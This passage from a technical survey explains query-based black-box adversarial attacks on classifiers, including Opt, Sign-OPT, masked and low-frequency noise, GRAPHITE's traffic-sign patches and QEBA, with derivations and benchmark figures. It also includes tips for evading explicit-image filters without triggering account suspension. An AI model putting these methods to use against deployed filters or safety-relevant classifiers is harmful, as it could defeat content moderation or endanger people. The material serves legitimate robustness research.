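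This result gives every query equal weight. About half the queries in a binary search fall on the original label's side, and some targets penalise those more heavily. A filter for explicit images, for example, may suspend an account after a few flagged uploads. For such targets, Salmani and colleagues place each query nearer the misclassified end of the bracket, instead of at the midpoint, so that it is less likely to be flagged. When a flagged query had 1,000 times the weight of any other, the weighted query total for ordinary binary search was about 2.5 times that of their version.

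### Several crossings on one line

Binary search finds a crossing, but if there are several, it may not find the nearest. Suppose the original is at position 0 on a line of length 16, and the model gives a wrong label between 3 and 5 and again from 11.2 onwards. The first query, at 8, returns the original label, so the search discards everything below 8, including the crossing at 3. It then queries 12, 10, 11 and 11.5, and closes in on 11.2. The result is a valid adversarial example, but it is almost four times as far from the original as the nearest one.

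Where the midpoints fall determines which crossing the search finds. If the nearer wrong-label region lay between 7 and 9 instead, the first query would land inside it and the search would end at 7. The attacker cannot tell from the returned labels which case occurred, because both searches end at a real boundary.

To reduce this risk when they first measure a direction, Cheng, Le and colleagues query equally spaced points along it, moving away from the original, until the label changes. They then run a binary search within the last step. In the example, steps of 1 would find the nearer region within four queries. Small steps take many queries, but large ones can skip a narrow wrong-label region. In *Sign-OPT*, Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) also warn that binary search alone is reliable only in a small local region.

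### From labels to a distance

The attack of Cheng, Le and colleagues, known as Opt, uses these searches to turn labels into a number that varies gradually. For a direction v, the boundary distance is

g(v) = the smallest r > 0 for which the model mislabels x + r · v/‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. For a targeted attack, the model must give the target label instead of just any wrong one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, use essentially the same definition. The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest boundary distance, and the point where that direction meets the boundary is the adversarial example.

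The label jumps at the boundary, but g usually changes only slightly when the direction changes slightly, so g can have a useful gradient even though the label doesn't. Cheng, Le and colleagues show this with two-dimensional examples, including a decision-tree model whose output is piecewise constant. They do not prove that this holds for real networks. It can fail if a small turn makes the line miss a nearby wrong-label region, because g then jumps to the distance of the next crossing.

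Opt estimates the gradient of g at v with the same one-sided estimator that score-based attacks use for the gradient of the loss at the picture. It uses 20 noise directions uᵢ per step and a smoothing size β of 0.005. Each value of g(v + βuᵢ) requires its own search. The search starts from the known distance g(v), since a slightly different direction should have a similar one, and moves outwards or inwards by 1% at a time until the label changes. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the last two points. At a distance of 10, the interval is about 0.1 long, and narrowing it to a tolerance of 0.001 takes seven queries. Setting up the interval takes two more, for a total of nine, or more if the boundary has moved by over 1%. Cheng, Singh and colleagues say a search usually takes "tens of queries", so an estimate of about ten is low.

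Search errors distort the estimate just as rounding errors in a score do. If each distance can be too large by up to 0.001, the measured slope can be wrong by up to 0.2. Halving these errors takes one more query per search. Cheng, Le and colleagues prove that if g is smooth and the searches are precise enough, the number of steps needed to reach a nearly flat point of g grows at most in proportion to d. The search over directions therefore has the same dimension problem as score-based attacks.

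Opt can also attack models that have no gradient. Cheng, Le and colleagues tested it on gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small decision trees. It fooled a tree model trained on MNIST using about 32,000 queries per image, and the altered images were an average l2 distance of 0.55 from the originals.

### Whether Opt improved on the Boundary Attack

In experiments by Cheng, Le and colleagues, Opt clearly outperformed the Boundary Attack on MNIST. In untargeted attacks, it reached an average l2 distance of 1.05 with about 52,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 1.11 after 143,000. The advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where Opt reached 3.11 after 237,000 queries and the Boundary Attack reached 3.77 after 261,000. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack reached a slightly smaller distance than Opt, 0.221 compared with 0.237, after about 141,000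 queries each.

Brunner and colleagues could not confirm Opt's advantage. In their targeted test on ImageNet, Opt met the distance limit on 7% of pictures within 15,000 queries, compared with 33% for the Boundary Attack. They ran Opt with its recommended settings but chose their own step sizes for the Boundary Attack, which performed better than in earlier papers. Their query limit was also much smaller than the query counts that Cheng, Le and colleagues reported for ImageNet, and Opt uses many queries on searches before each step. Both sets of results can be right, but together they don't support a general claim that Opt is more efficient.

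### One query per direction

Sign-OPT keeps the boundary distance but removes the search from each random direction. It asks only whether the new direction has a smaller boundary distance than the old one, which takes a single query. The attacker places a picture at the old distance along the new direction,

x + g(v) · (v + βu)/‖v + βu‖

and checks its label. A wrong label means that the new direction reaches the boundary sooner, so the attacker records −1. The original label suggests that the boundary is farther away, and they record +1. They multiply each u by its sign and average the results to estimate the direction in which g increases. After a step in the opposite direction, one binary search gives the new g(v).

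A wrong label proves that the new boundary distance is no larger than the old one, because g is the smallest distance at which the model errs, but the original label does not prove that the new distance is larger, since the line could have entered and left a wrong-label region closer to the original picture. Sign-OPT therefore also relies on the line crossing the boundary only once nearby. It needs an accurate g(v) as well, because an overestimate places every test picture too far out and produces too many wrong labels.

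Suppose the attacker uses 200 directions and each binary search takes 10 queries. Searching every direction takes 2,000 queries, plus 10 for g(v), whereas Sign-OPT takes 200 plus 10. Sign-OPT therefore reduces the number of queries by a factor of about 9.6, not counting those that both methods use to choose a step size.

In practice, Opt used 20 directions and Sign-OPT 200. At ten queries per search, both cost 210 queries per step, so the real choice is between 20 measured slopes and 200 signs. If g is nearly linear over such small changes and the noise is Gaussian, 20 slopes give a cosine with the true gradient of about √(20/d). For n signs, the cosine is about

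√(2/π) · √(n/d) ≈ 0.80 · √(n/d)

The factor of 0.80 is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. It appears because a sign gives the same weight to a direction nearly perpendicular to the gradient as to one close to it. With d = 150,528, the cosine is 0.012 for the 20 slopes and 0.029 for the 200 signs. About 31 signs would match the 20 slopes, using 31 queries instead of 200. This reduces the number of queries by a factor of a little over six, within the range of five to ten that Cheng, Singh and colleagues report from their experiments.

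The Sign-OPT paper also tests SVM-OPT, which tries to get more out of the same signs by finding the shortest vector that agrees with all of them. This is the same problem as training a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes. SVM-OPT performed about as well as the simple average. The number of directions did not affect the distance that Sign-OPT eventually reached, but using too few made the estimates noisy and slowed the attack. The paper uses 200 directions, a number chosen by tuning on a few examples.

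The convergence theorem for Sign-OPT is less reassuring than these experiments. For T steps with Q directions each, it bounds the size of the gradient of g by a quantity proportional to √(d/T) + d/√Q. More steps shrink the first term but not the second, which is small only when Q is much larger than d². For an ImageNet picture, d² is about 23 billion, so the theorem does not explain why 200 directions are enough.

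The table shows the results of Cheng, Singh and colleagues for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet pictures. Each cell gives the l2 distance, followed by the share of pictures within a distance of 3.0.

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 30,000 queries | 160,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 209.63 (0%) | 17.40 (16.6%) | 4.62 (41.6%) |
| Opt | 83.85 (2.0%) | 16.77 (14.0%) | 4.27 (34.0%) |
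| Sign-OPT | 23.19 (8.0%) | 2.99 (50.0%) | 1.21 (90.0%) |

Cheng, Singh and colleagues describe the distances as averages in one place and medians in another. Medians seem more likely, since a distance of 2.99 is reported alongside 50% of results falling within 3.0. Opt and the Boundary Attack reach similar distances from 30,000 queries onwards. This again suggests that Opt's formulation brought little benefit on ImageNet until Sign-OPT reduced the number of queries it needed.

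After 160,000 queries, Sign-OPT was ahead of the white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner, which reached 1.51 and brought 80% of the pictures within 3.0. A white-box attacker could also run Sign-OPT, so the white-box attack probably did not perform as well as it could have. At 4,000 queries, Sign-OPT had 8% of the pictures within 3.0, while another label-only attack had 12%. That attack, Brunner and colleagues' version of the Boundary Attack, draws smoother noise and restricts it with a mask. It was still at 12% after 160,000 queries.

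## From 2018: Restricting the noise with a mask

The Boundary Attack, NES and Sign-OPT all spread their noise over the whole picture, so every estimate or random step has to contend with all d values. An attacker who suspects that only part of the picture matters can keep the noise there. To do this, they make masked noise u by multiplying Gaussian noise z, entry by entry, by a mask M with a weight from 0 to 1 for each pixel or colour value:

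u = M * z

A mask of zeros and ones marks out a region, while a graded mask also has weights between zero and one, which weaken the noise without removing it.

### What the masked estimate converges to

To estimate a gradient, the attacker puts masked noise into the one-sided estimator in place of ordinary noise:

ĝ = (1/n) · Σ [ (L(x + σ · M * zᵢ) − L(x)) / σ ] · (M * zᵢ)

The mask acts twice here. It scales the noise that goes into the picture, and it scales the result again when the attacker multiplies the measured slope by the same noise. If the loss is linear over the distance the noise covers, each value in the picture adds its own slope, times its weight, times its random number, to the measured slope. The attacker multiplies this sum by the weight and random number of one particular value. As with unmasked noise, only that value's own term survives the averaging. For the whole picture,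 the estimate therefore averages to

M² * ∇L(x)

Squaring does not change zeros and ones, so a 0/1 mask gives the true gradient inside the mask and 0 outside it. A graded mask distorts the gradient.

The two-value picture with slopes 3 and 1 shows both cases. Without a mask, the noise patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) gave the exact gradient. The mask (1, 0) turns both patterns into (1, 0). Each raises the loss by 3σ and contributes (3, 0), so the average is also (3, 0). This gives the correct slope for the first value but zero for the second. The mask (1, 0.5) turns the patterns into (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), which raise the loss by 3.5σ and 2.5σ. They contribute (3.5, 1.75) and (2.5, −1.25), which average to (3, 0.25), so halving the second value's weight reduces its estimated slope to a quarter of the true one.

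The attacker can correct the distortion by dividing each entry by its squared weight, but this magnifies the random error most where the weight is smallest. PGD with an l-infinity limit can skip the correction because it uses only the signs of the entries, which squared weights cannot flip. A low weight still makes the sign wrong more often, because halving the weight cuts the signal in that entry to a quarter but the random error only to a half.

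### When a mask improves the estimate

The calculation below is original to this report. Like the unmasked cosine formula, √(n/(n + d + 1)), it assumes Gaussian noise and a locally linear loss.

Suppose a 0/1 mask keeps k of the d values, and those k values hold a share r of the squared length of the gradient. Inside the mask, the attacker has the old problem with k values instead of d, so the estimate has a cosine of about √(n/(n + k + 1)) with the masked part of the gradient. The masked part has a cosine of √r with the full gradient. The sideways errors in the estimate lie inside the mask, at right angles to the masked part, and so they are also at right angles to the full gradient. The two cosines therefore multiply:

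cosine ≈ √( r·n / (n + k + 1) )

When n is far below k, this is about √(rn/k), compared with √(n/d) for unmasked noise. The mask helps if it keeps a larger share of the squared gradient (r) than of the values (k/d).

An ImageNet picture has d = 150,528 values, and a mask that keeps a tenth of them leaves k = 15,053. With 100 noise directions, unmasked noise gives a cosine of 0.026 between the estimated and true gradients. If the kept values account for half of the gradient's squared norm, masked noise raises the cosine to 0.057, which unmasked noise would need about 500 directions to match. If they account for 5%, the cosine is only 0.018. The table compares masked and unmasked noise for larger numbers of directions.

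| Directions n | No mask | Mask with r = 0.5 | Mask with r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.057 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 0.081 | 0.176 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 0.250 | 0.447 | 0.141 |
| 100,000 | 0.632 | 0.659 | 0.208 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.932 | 0.702 | 0.222 |

More queries cannot recover the part of the gradient outside the mask, so the cosine never exceeds √r, which is 0.71 for r = 0.5. Setting the two formulas equal shows where unmasked noise catches up:

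n = ( r(d + 1) − (k + 1) ) / (1 − r)

For r = 0.5 this is about 120,000 directions, where both cosines are 0.67. Few attacks could use that many directions for one estimate, so in practice the ceiling matters less than the choice of region.

A mask that keeps a random tenth of the values holds about a tenth of the squared gradient, so r ≈ k/d. Such a mask barely changes the accuracy of the gradient estimate when queries are few, and otherwise only lowers the maximum accuracy the estimate can reach. A mask helps only if it is chosen using knowledge of where the gradient is large.

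An attacker who sees scores can test that knowledge by estimating r. The squared slopes measured with ordinary noise average to the squared length of the gradient, and those measured with masked noise average to r times that, so the ratio of the second average to the first estimates r. With 100 measurements of each kind, the ratio has a typical error of about 20%, which is small enough to distinguish a mask with r = 0.5 from one with r = 0.05. The attacker can then reuse the masked measurements in the gradient estimate, so only the unmasked ones require extra queries.

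A higher cosine means more progress for a given l2 length. Under an l-infinity limit, using a mask can still be a mistake, because every value may move by ε and the mask leaves those outside it unchanged. In the same linear model, with few directions, a signed step inside the mask raises the loss by only √r times as much as a signed step over the whole picture, or 71% as much for r = 0.5. The signs inside the mask are right more often, but this does not make up for leaving the other values unchanged. Masked gradient estimates suit an attacker who has to limit the l2 length or the number of changed pixels.

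### A mask from two pictures the attacker already has

Brunner and colleagues add a mask to the Boundary Attack. At every step the attacker holds both the original x and the current misclassified picture x′, and the mask is the size of the difference between them:

M = |x′ − x|

The attacker draws noise for the sideways step, multiplies it by the mask M and rescales the product to the normal length, so the mask changes where the noise falls but not its overall strength. The difference between the pictures changes as the attack proceeds, so the attacker recomputes the mask at each step, which requires no queries.

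The mask applies more noise to pixels that are still far from their values in the original image. If a pixel already matches the original, noise can only move it away. In a targeted attack that turned a snowplow into a Chesapeake Bay retriever, the mask was especially effective because the starting picture and the original had similar backgrounds.

The Boundary Attack keeps or discards each noisy step individually and does not average the steps into a gradient estimate, so neither the factor M² nor the cosine formula applies. The mask improves the attack if it makes a step more likely to succeed or lets a successful step cover more distance.

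Brunner and colleagues call the mask a bias and combine it with two others. One replaces independent noise on each pixel with smooth, low-frequency noise. The other uses a surrogate model. The attacker computes the surrogate's gradient, projects it so that it points along the sphere around the original, and mixes it with the random step, giving the gradient a weight of w and the random step a weight of 1 − w. Brunner and colleagues found that a w of up to 0.5 generally works well. Because the random part remains, a poor surrogate slows the attack without stopping it.

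They compared the biases in the same targeted test they had used for Opt, on 1,000 ImageNet images with an l2 limit of 25.89 and 15,000 queries.

| Biases added to the Boundary Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Mask | 44% |
| Low-frequency noise | 57% |
| Mask and low-frequency noise | 80% |
| Mask, low-frequency noise and surrogate gradients | 85% |

The mask raises the success rate by 11 percentage points on its own and by 23 points when the noise is already smooth. With 1,000 pictures, each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points or less, so neither gain is likely to be due to chance. The surrogate gradients add the least, which Brunner and colleagues attribute to a weak surrogate.

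With all three biases, the label-only attack needed a median of 5,432 queries, fewer than the 11,550 that Ilyas and colleagues reported for the NES attack with full scores. But it had an easier task, because its l2 limit is looser than the l-infinity limit in the NES test.

The evidence for the mask is narrower than the evidence for smooth noise. The first version of the paper did not use a mask. Neither did the entry that won second place in the targeted track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, a competition between attacks and defended classifiers. That entry used smooth noise and surrogate gradients.

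Brunner and colleagues also tuned the attack for small budgets. The original code set both relative step sizes to 0.01, but they used 0.05 for the sideways step and 0.002 for the step towards the original image. They shrink both steps after each failure, and return to the full sizes after a success or 50 consecutive failures. This works well early on, but beyond about 10,000 queries the attack wastes queries by repeatedly returning to steps that are too large. That may be why Cheng, Singh and colleagues found no improvement in its success rate between 4,000 and 160,000 queries.

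### Dividing the whole picture into groups

An attacker who does not know which region matters can divide the picture into groups and use each in turn as a 0/1 mask. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues randomize only how they group the values. They raise all the values in a group by the same small amount, query the model, lower them all by that amount, and query it again. The difference gives the average slope of the group, which they assign to every value in it.

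With groups of 8, a full pass takes 196 queries on MNIST and 768 on CIFAR-10, an eighth of what testing every value would take. Under an l-infinity limit of 8 brightness levels, an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 with a single signed step succeeded 66.8% of the time with groups and 86.0% with the full set of slopes. With ten steps, the success rates were 99.0% for groups, using 7,680 queries, and 100% for the full slopes, using 61,440. The gap was larger for iterated targeted attacks on MNIST, which succeeded on nearly every image with full slopes but on only about 74% with groups.

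If the slopes within a group are unrelated, the group average approximates each of them poorly, and the resulting estimate has a cosine of about √(1/8), or 0.35, with the true gradient. The unmasked formula gives 0.33 for Gaussian noise with the same 768 queries, used in plus and minus pairs. Random groups therefore give almost no better direction than random noise. Bhagoji and colleagues found random groups more effective than SPSA, a method that follows one random direction per step. On CIFAR-10, SPSA succeeded on 88.0% of images with the same number of queries as the grouped attack. But SPSA took thousands of tiny steps where the grouped attack took ten, and its convergence was much more sensitive to the step sizes, so the gap need not reflect a better gradient estimate.

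Groups of pixels can work better if their members have something in common. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2023; preprint posted again in 2025) groups pixels by position and colour into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, such as a piece of sky or a sleeve. A standard clustering algorithm finds these patches from the original picture alone, so finding them takes some computation but no queries.

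Superpixel Attack uses the model's scores and works under an l-infinity limit. It adds no random noise and estimates no gradient. The attacker starts with a perturbation of +ε in every colour channel of every pixel, then flips the sign in one superpixel and one channel at a time, keeping each flip unless the loss falls. Each flip takes one query. After trying every superpixel in every channel, the attacker divides the picture again into four times as many superpixels. If the clustering returned exactly the number requested, the rounds with 4, 16, 64 and 256 superpixels would take 12, 48, 192 and 768 queries, so a budget of 1,000 queries would run out near the end of the fourth round.

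Oe and colleagues chose the shape of the regions by varying how strongly the clustering weighs position against colour. The resulting regions ranged from near-perfect squares to ragged patches of even colour. On one ResNet-18 network, the attack did best with regions that were both compact and even in colour. This comparison kept the search method fixed, so it is the best evidence that the shape itself matters.

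They then compared the complete Superpixel Attack with four other attacks on 19 ImageNet networks, most of them trained to resist attacks, using 5,000 pictures and an l-infinity limit of 4/255. Its success rate was higher than that of the best other attack by an average of 1.65 percentage points after 100 queries and 2.10 after 1,000. It did worse only on an ordinary ResNet-50 at 100 queries, where it succeeded 47.52% of the time and SignHunter, which divides the picture into horizontal strips, succeeded 50.08% of the time. By 1,000 queries, Superpixel Attack had the higher success rate on this network too.

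The gain is small but consistent. Part of it may come from the search method, which differs from the competing attacks' methods. The success rates look higher than they would under a stricter count, because Oe and colleagues divide all misclassified pictures by all pictures, including those the network got wrong before the attack.

### Spending queries to choose a region

*GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) uses many queries to the target model to find where it is sensitive, which colour segments and picture differences cannot show. The target is a traffic-sign classifier that returns only labels, and the attack looks for changes that cover a small part of the sign and still work when the viewpoint or lighting varies.

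They first need to get a gradual score from labels. They apply 100 random transformations to the altered picture, such as rotation, blur and changes in brightness, and measure the share of results that receive the target label. They call this share transform-robustness, and each measurement takes 100 queries. It serves the same purpose as the share of noisy copies in the label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues.

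The mask starts out covering the whole sign, and inside it the attacker pastes the pixels of a picture from the target class. The attacker then removes small square patches of the mask, exposing the original sign beneath, in three stages:

1. Remove each patch on its own, measure how much transform-robustness drops, and sort the patches by the size of the drop.
2. Run a binary search over the sorted list to find how many of the least important patches can go at once while transform-robustness stays at 85% or more.
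3. Go through the remaining patches in order. Remove each one if this improves a weighted balance of mask size and transform-robustness, and if transform-robustness stays above 65%.

With 500 patches, sorting takes 50,000 queries, the binary search takes about nine measurements, or 900 queries, and the last stage can take up to 50,000 more. Like a search along a line between two pictures, the binary search assumes a single crossing, here of the 85% transform-robustness threshold. If transform-robustness falls below 85% and then rises above it again, the search may stop at the wrong place.

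Once the mask is fixed, Feng and colleagues improve the pasted pixels. They add random noise inside the mask, measure the change in transform-robustness, and use the random-direction estimator to find a better perturbation. Each estimate uses 10 directions and takes about 1,100 queries, including those for the measurement without noise.

They ran the attack on all 1,806 pairs of original and target signs. On average, it took 126,000 queries, changed 170 of the 1,024 pixels on a 32 × 32 grid, and reached a transform-robustness of 77.8%. They then put the patches in random order, which makes the first two stages unnecessary. The average fell to 62,100 queries, while the mask grew to 176 pixels and transform-robustness fell to 76.4%. Ranking the patches therefore doubled the number of queries but barely improved mask size or transform-robustness. Most of the benefit came from the last stage,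 which tests each removal before accepting it.

Dropping the requirement for robustness saves far more queries. With a random order and one transformation in place of 100, the attack used an average of 572 queries. For 92.2% of the pairs, the result fooled the classifier under at least some of the test transformations, although the average transform-robustness was only 19.9%.

Feng and colleagues first tried to choose the mask from estimated gradients, by removing the pixels that seemed to matter least. In the version that applied noise directly to transform-robustness, the estimates soon became zero, so the attack could not rank the pixels and stopped with 991 of the 1,024 pixels still in the mask. They also prove that finding the best perturbation within a limited mask size is NP-complete, which rules out an efficient exact method unless P = NP.

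Other attacks use a ready-made measure of importance. *Sensitive region aware black box adversarial attacks* (2023) builds a sensitivity map of each image, using a method meant to transfer between models, and then refines the choice of regions with an evolution strategy. With access to scores, it reports a 96.43% success rate on ImageNet while changing less than 20% of the pixels. Changing a small region can therefore be enough to change a label, but the paper does not give the region's share of the squared gradient, so its results do not show whether r exceeds k/d for a given mask.

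Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, apply the idea to tabular data, such as credit applications, where each input is a short list of features. They rank the features by SHAP value, an estimate of how much each feature contributed to a prediction. At each step, the attacker picks one feature, with probability proportional to the size of its SHAP value, and changes only that feature. For a numerical feature, the change is Gaussian noise, which amounts to masked noise with a single 1 in the mask. When the label changes, a binary search locates the boundary, and the attacker then moves the features back towards their original values one at a time.

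The attack succeeded in at least 95% of cases on every data set and model tested, from decision trees to transformers. The total number of queries is less clear, because Kazoom and colleagues count those for the binary search and for moving the features back, but not any needed for the SHAP values. An exact SHAP value compares predictions with and without a feature for every combination of the others. Computing exact values for four features takes predictions on 16 combinations, and for 20 features more than a million, so practical methods use a sample. If the attacker computes the values on the target model, each prediction is a query. SHAP also normally explains a numerical output, which a label-only target does not return. If the attacker uses a surrogate model instead, the ranking takes no queries but may not suit the target.

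Kazoom and colleagues measure effort in iterations, with a maximum of 10. On two of the five data sets, the average is exactly 10 for seven of the eight models, so every run on those models used all 10 iterations. The exception is RoBERTa, a language model, when used without fine-tuning. Their main comparison sets the complete attack against results from earlier papers, so it does not isolate what the SHAP ranking contributes. The random-order result in GRAPHITE is a reason to test that separately.

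### When the mask is wrong

Feng and colleagues normally keep the mask within the outline of the sign, but triangular signs have too little room for some targets. When they tried to get a Yield sign classified as a Stop sign, transform-robustness remained at 0% even though the mask kept all 436 available pixels. Allowing the mask to extend beyond the outline raised average transform-robustness over all pairs from 77.8% to 86.7%. It also reduced the average mask size from 170 to 147 pixels, because the attacker could choose better pixels, but increased the number of queries from 126,000 to 149,000.

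Restricting the noise to a fixed region can make an attack fail. In a white-box experiment on 90 pairs of signs, Feng and colleagues optimized a square patch at each corner and at the centre of the picture. The patches reached a transform-robustness of more than 80% for only 4 pairs, while masks shaped by the gradient did so for 84. The masks covered an average of 6.35% of the image, and the squares covered 6.88%. Both attacks had exact gradients, so the difference came mostly from where they could make changes.

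Dividing the whole picture into groups is safer because it tests every pixel, but a bad division still wastes queries. If a random group contains two values with slopes of 3 and −3, their effects cancel and the measured slope is 0. New random groups at the next step will probably separate them. In Superpixel Attack, flipping a region whose parts need opposite signs may not help, but the next round divides the picture more finely, which gives the attacker another chance to separate them.

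The mask of Brunner and colleagues changes during the attack, but it can still prevent the attack from correcting a mistake. A pixel that exactly matches the original has a weight of 0, so the sideways step can no longer change it, even if a change there would lead deeper into the wrong-label region. A low weight has the same effect to a lesser degree. In an attack that changed an image's label from goose to lipstick, adding the mask to the surrogate gradients gave a slightly worse result than the surrogate gradients alone, but adding both the mask and smooth noise gave a clearly better one.

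## From 2018: Smooth noise and low-dimensional subspaces

An attacker who doesn't know which pixels matter can still search fewer dimensions by letting every pixel change, but not independently of the others. The possible perturbations then form a subspace of all weighted sums of k fixed patterns, where k is far smaller than the number of values d.

### Deleting pixels or tying them together

Suppose the loss has slopes 3, 2, −1 and −2 at four neighbouring pixels. A mask that keeps the first two leaves two unknowns, and the best estimate is (3, 2, 0, 0). Tying the first two pixels together, and likewise the last two, also leaves two unknowns, the average slope of each pair. The best estimate is then (2.5, 2.5, −1.5, −1.5). The paired estimate keeps 94% of the gradient's squared length, compared with 72% for the mask. A signed step of size ε raises the loss by 8ε with the pairs and 5ε with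 the mask, because the paired step moves all four pixels in the right direction and the masked step moves only two.

Tying pixels together helps only if their slopes are similar. If the same slopes come in the order 3, −2, 2, −1, each pair averages 0.5, and the pairs keep less than 6% of the squared length, while the mask still keeps 72%.

To draw noise from a subspace, the attacker computes

u = W v

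where v is a list of k Gaussian random numbers and the columns of W are the k patterns, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The random-direction estimate then averages to the projection of the gradient onto the subspace. A 0/1 mask is the special case in which each pattern is a single pixel value, so the condition for masks carries over. With few noise directions, the restriction helps if r, the subspace's share of the gradient's squared length, is larger than k/d, its share of the dimensions.

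Smooth patterns should work better because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, and *Prior Convictions* found that neighbouring entries of the gradient tend to be alike too.

### Perlin noise and cosine waves

Brunner and colleagues used Perlin noise, a computer-graphics method for drawing natural-looking textures, as the smooth noise in their version of the Boundary Attack. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. A coarse grid of points covers the image, and each point defines a ramp that is zero at the point and rises in a random direction. Each pixel's value is a smooth blend of the ramps from the four surrounding points. If the points are 28 pixels apart, 81 directions determine all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 noise image.

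Co and colleagues passed this noise through a sine function, which turns it into distinct bands. They searched only four parameters, such as the grid spacing and the frequency of the sine, and did not estimate a gradient. Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next query, needed fewer than 10 queries per successful untargeted attack on average, about a fifth of what random parameter choices needed. The bands have many edges, so smoothness cannot explain the result. Some single patterns fooled a network on up to 90% of the images, which suggests that the networks were vulnerable to this kind of texture.

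Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, build smooth noise with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), the method JPEG uses to compress photographs. The DCT writes an N × N picture as a weighted sum of N² waves. Along each side of the picture, a wave follows

cos( π(i + ½)j / N )

where i is the pixel position and j the frequency. The attacker draws random weights for the waves with low frequencies in both directions, sets all other weights to zero, and converts the result back into pixels. Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction leaves 28 × 28 waves per colour channel, or 2,352 numbers instead of 150,528. The waves are at right angles to each other, as the patterns in W must be.

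Guo and colleagues first tested the noise without any search. They added random noise of a fixed length to 1,000 ImageNet images and counted how often it changed a ResNet-50 network's prediction. Noise from about the lowest eighth of the frequencies changed the most predictions, and unrestricted noise changed the fewest.

They then put low-frequency noise into two existing attacks. The Boundary Attack needed about a quarter as many queries, with a median of roughly 1,000 to make the change imperceptible, and the NES attack needed about half as many. The Boundary Attack's improvement may not come entirely from smooth noise, because Guo and colleagues also fixed the size of the sideways step, which they say halves the number of queries. They also chose the range of frequencies separately for each picture, by starting runs with several ranges and repeatedly dropping the less successful half.

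For targeted attacks, low-frequency NES needed a median of about 12,000 queries. That is no better than the 11,550 that Ilyas and colleagues reported for ordinary noise, so the two tests were probably not equally hard.

### Tiles in the bandit method

The bandit attack in *Prior Convictions* combines a subspace with a memory of earlier steps. In NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, the true gradients at successive steps typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so most of what the attacker learns at one step remains useful at the next. NES doesn't use this information and starts each estimate from scratch.

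The bandit attacker keeps a running guess v of the gradient. In each round they draw a noise pattern u and make two queries, one with the picture shifted slightly along v + δu and the other along v − δu. They adjust v towards whichever gives the higher loss, then move the picture along v. To add tiles, the attacker stores v and u on a coarse grid and enlarges them, so that all the pixels in a square tile receive the same value in each colour channel.

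*Prior Convictions* tested both ideas in untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, with a limit of 10,000 queries per picture. The query counts in the table are averages over the pictures on which NES succeeded.

| Attack | Failures, l-infinity | Queries, l-infinity | Failures, l2 | Queries, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandit with memory | 11.6% | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
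| Bandit with memory and tiles | 4.6% | 703 | 15.5% | 999 |

The last two rows differ only in the use of tiles, which reduced queries by a factor of 1.7 under the l-infinity limit and 2.4 under the l2 limit. Tiles also cut failures by more than half under the l-infinity limit and by almost half under the l2 limit. The bandit with memory alone averaged 1,781 queries over all its successes under the l-infinity limit, slightly more than NES, because it also succeeded on harder pictures.

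### AutoZOOM's small noise image

AutoZOOM searches for a short list of numbers, which a decoder turns into a full-size perturbation. The simpler of its two decoders enlarges a small noise image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new pixels by blending the nearest old ones. The other is the second half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress pictures and then reconstruct them. Tu and colleagues trained the autoencoder on unlabelled pictures, which takes no queries to the attacked model. On ImageNet, the list had about 3,100 numbers, 1.15% as many as the picture.

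They also ran the attack at full size for comparison. Searching the smaller space reduced queries by 35% to 40% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the attack never succeeded at full size, so the reported 95% reduction is a lower limit.

On ImageNet, a trained decoder needed only slightly fewer queries than simple enlargement to reach a first success, averaging 13,525 compared with 14,229. The difference was larger on CIFAR-10, 259 compared with 624 at one setting, but the decoder's first adversarial examples had about 27% more distortion. At that setting, simple enlargement needed fewer queries to reach the same distortion limit, 835 compared with 991. Tu and colleagues recommend simple enlargement as the practical choice because it needs no training.

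### QEBA's three subspaces

Li, Xu and colleagues, in *QEBA* (2020), apply the idea to HopSkipJumpAttack, a label-only attack that estimates a gradient at the decision boundary. They leave the rest of the attack unchanged and draw the noise from one of three subspaces:

- QEBA-S enlarges a small noise image by bilinear interpolation.
- QEBA-F uses the low frequencies of the DCT.
- QEBA-I uses patterns that are common in the gradients of other networks. Li and colleagues computed gradients for 280,000 images, averaged over five surrogate models, and extracted the main patterns with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of data varies most.

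All three subspaces have 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the full 150,528.

Li and colleagues prove that, with n noise directions and very small probes, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

c · ρ · √(n/k)

where ρ is the length of the gradient's projection onto the subspace divided by the gradient's full length, so ρ² = r. The constant c lies between 2/π and 1. In a space this large it is about 0.80, the same loss of accuracy that Sign-OPT incurs by using signs instead of measured slopes. With 100 queries and no restriction, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.02.

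In their experiments, ρ reached 0.5 with a sixteenth of the dimensions. The subspace then contains 25% of the gradient's squared length in 6.25% of the dimensions, which doubles the cosine to about 0.04. Li and colleagues report around 0.06, but their formula cannot give more than 0.052, even with c = 1. Doubling the cosine without restricting the noise to the subspace would take four times as many queries.

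The proof assumes that the patterns are orthogonal, but the enlarged pixels of QEBA-S are not, because neighbouring ones overlap. The overlap makes some combinations stronger than others, which distorts the estimate much as a graded mask does. This did no visible harm in practice.

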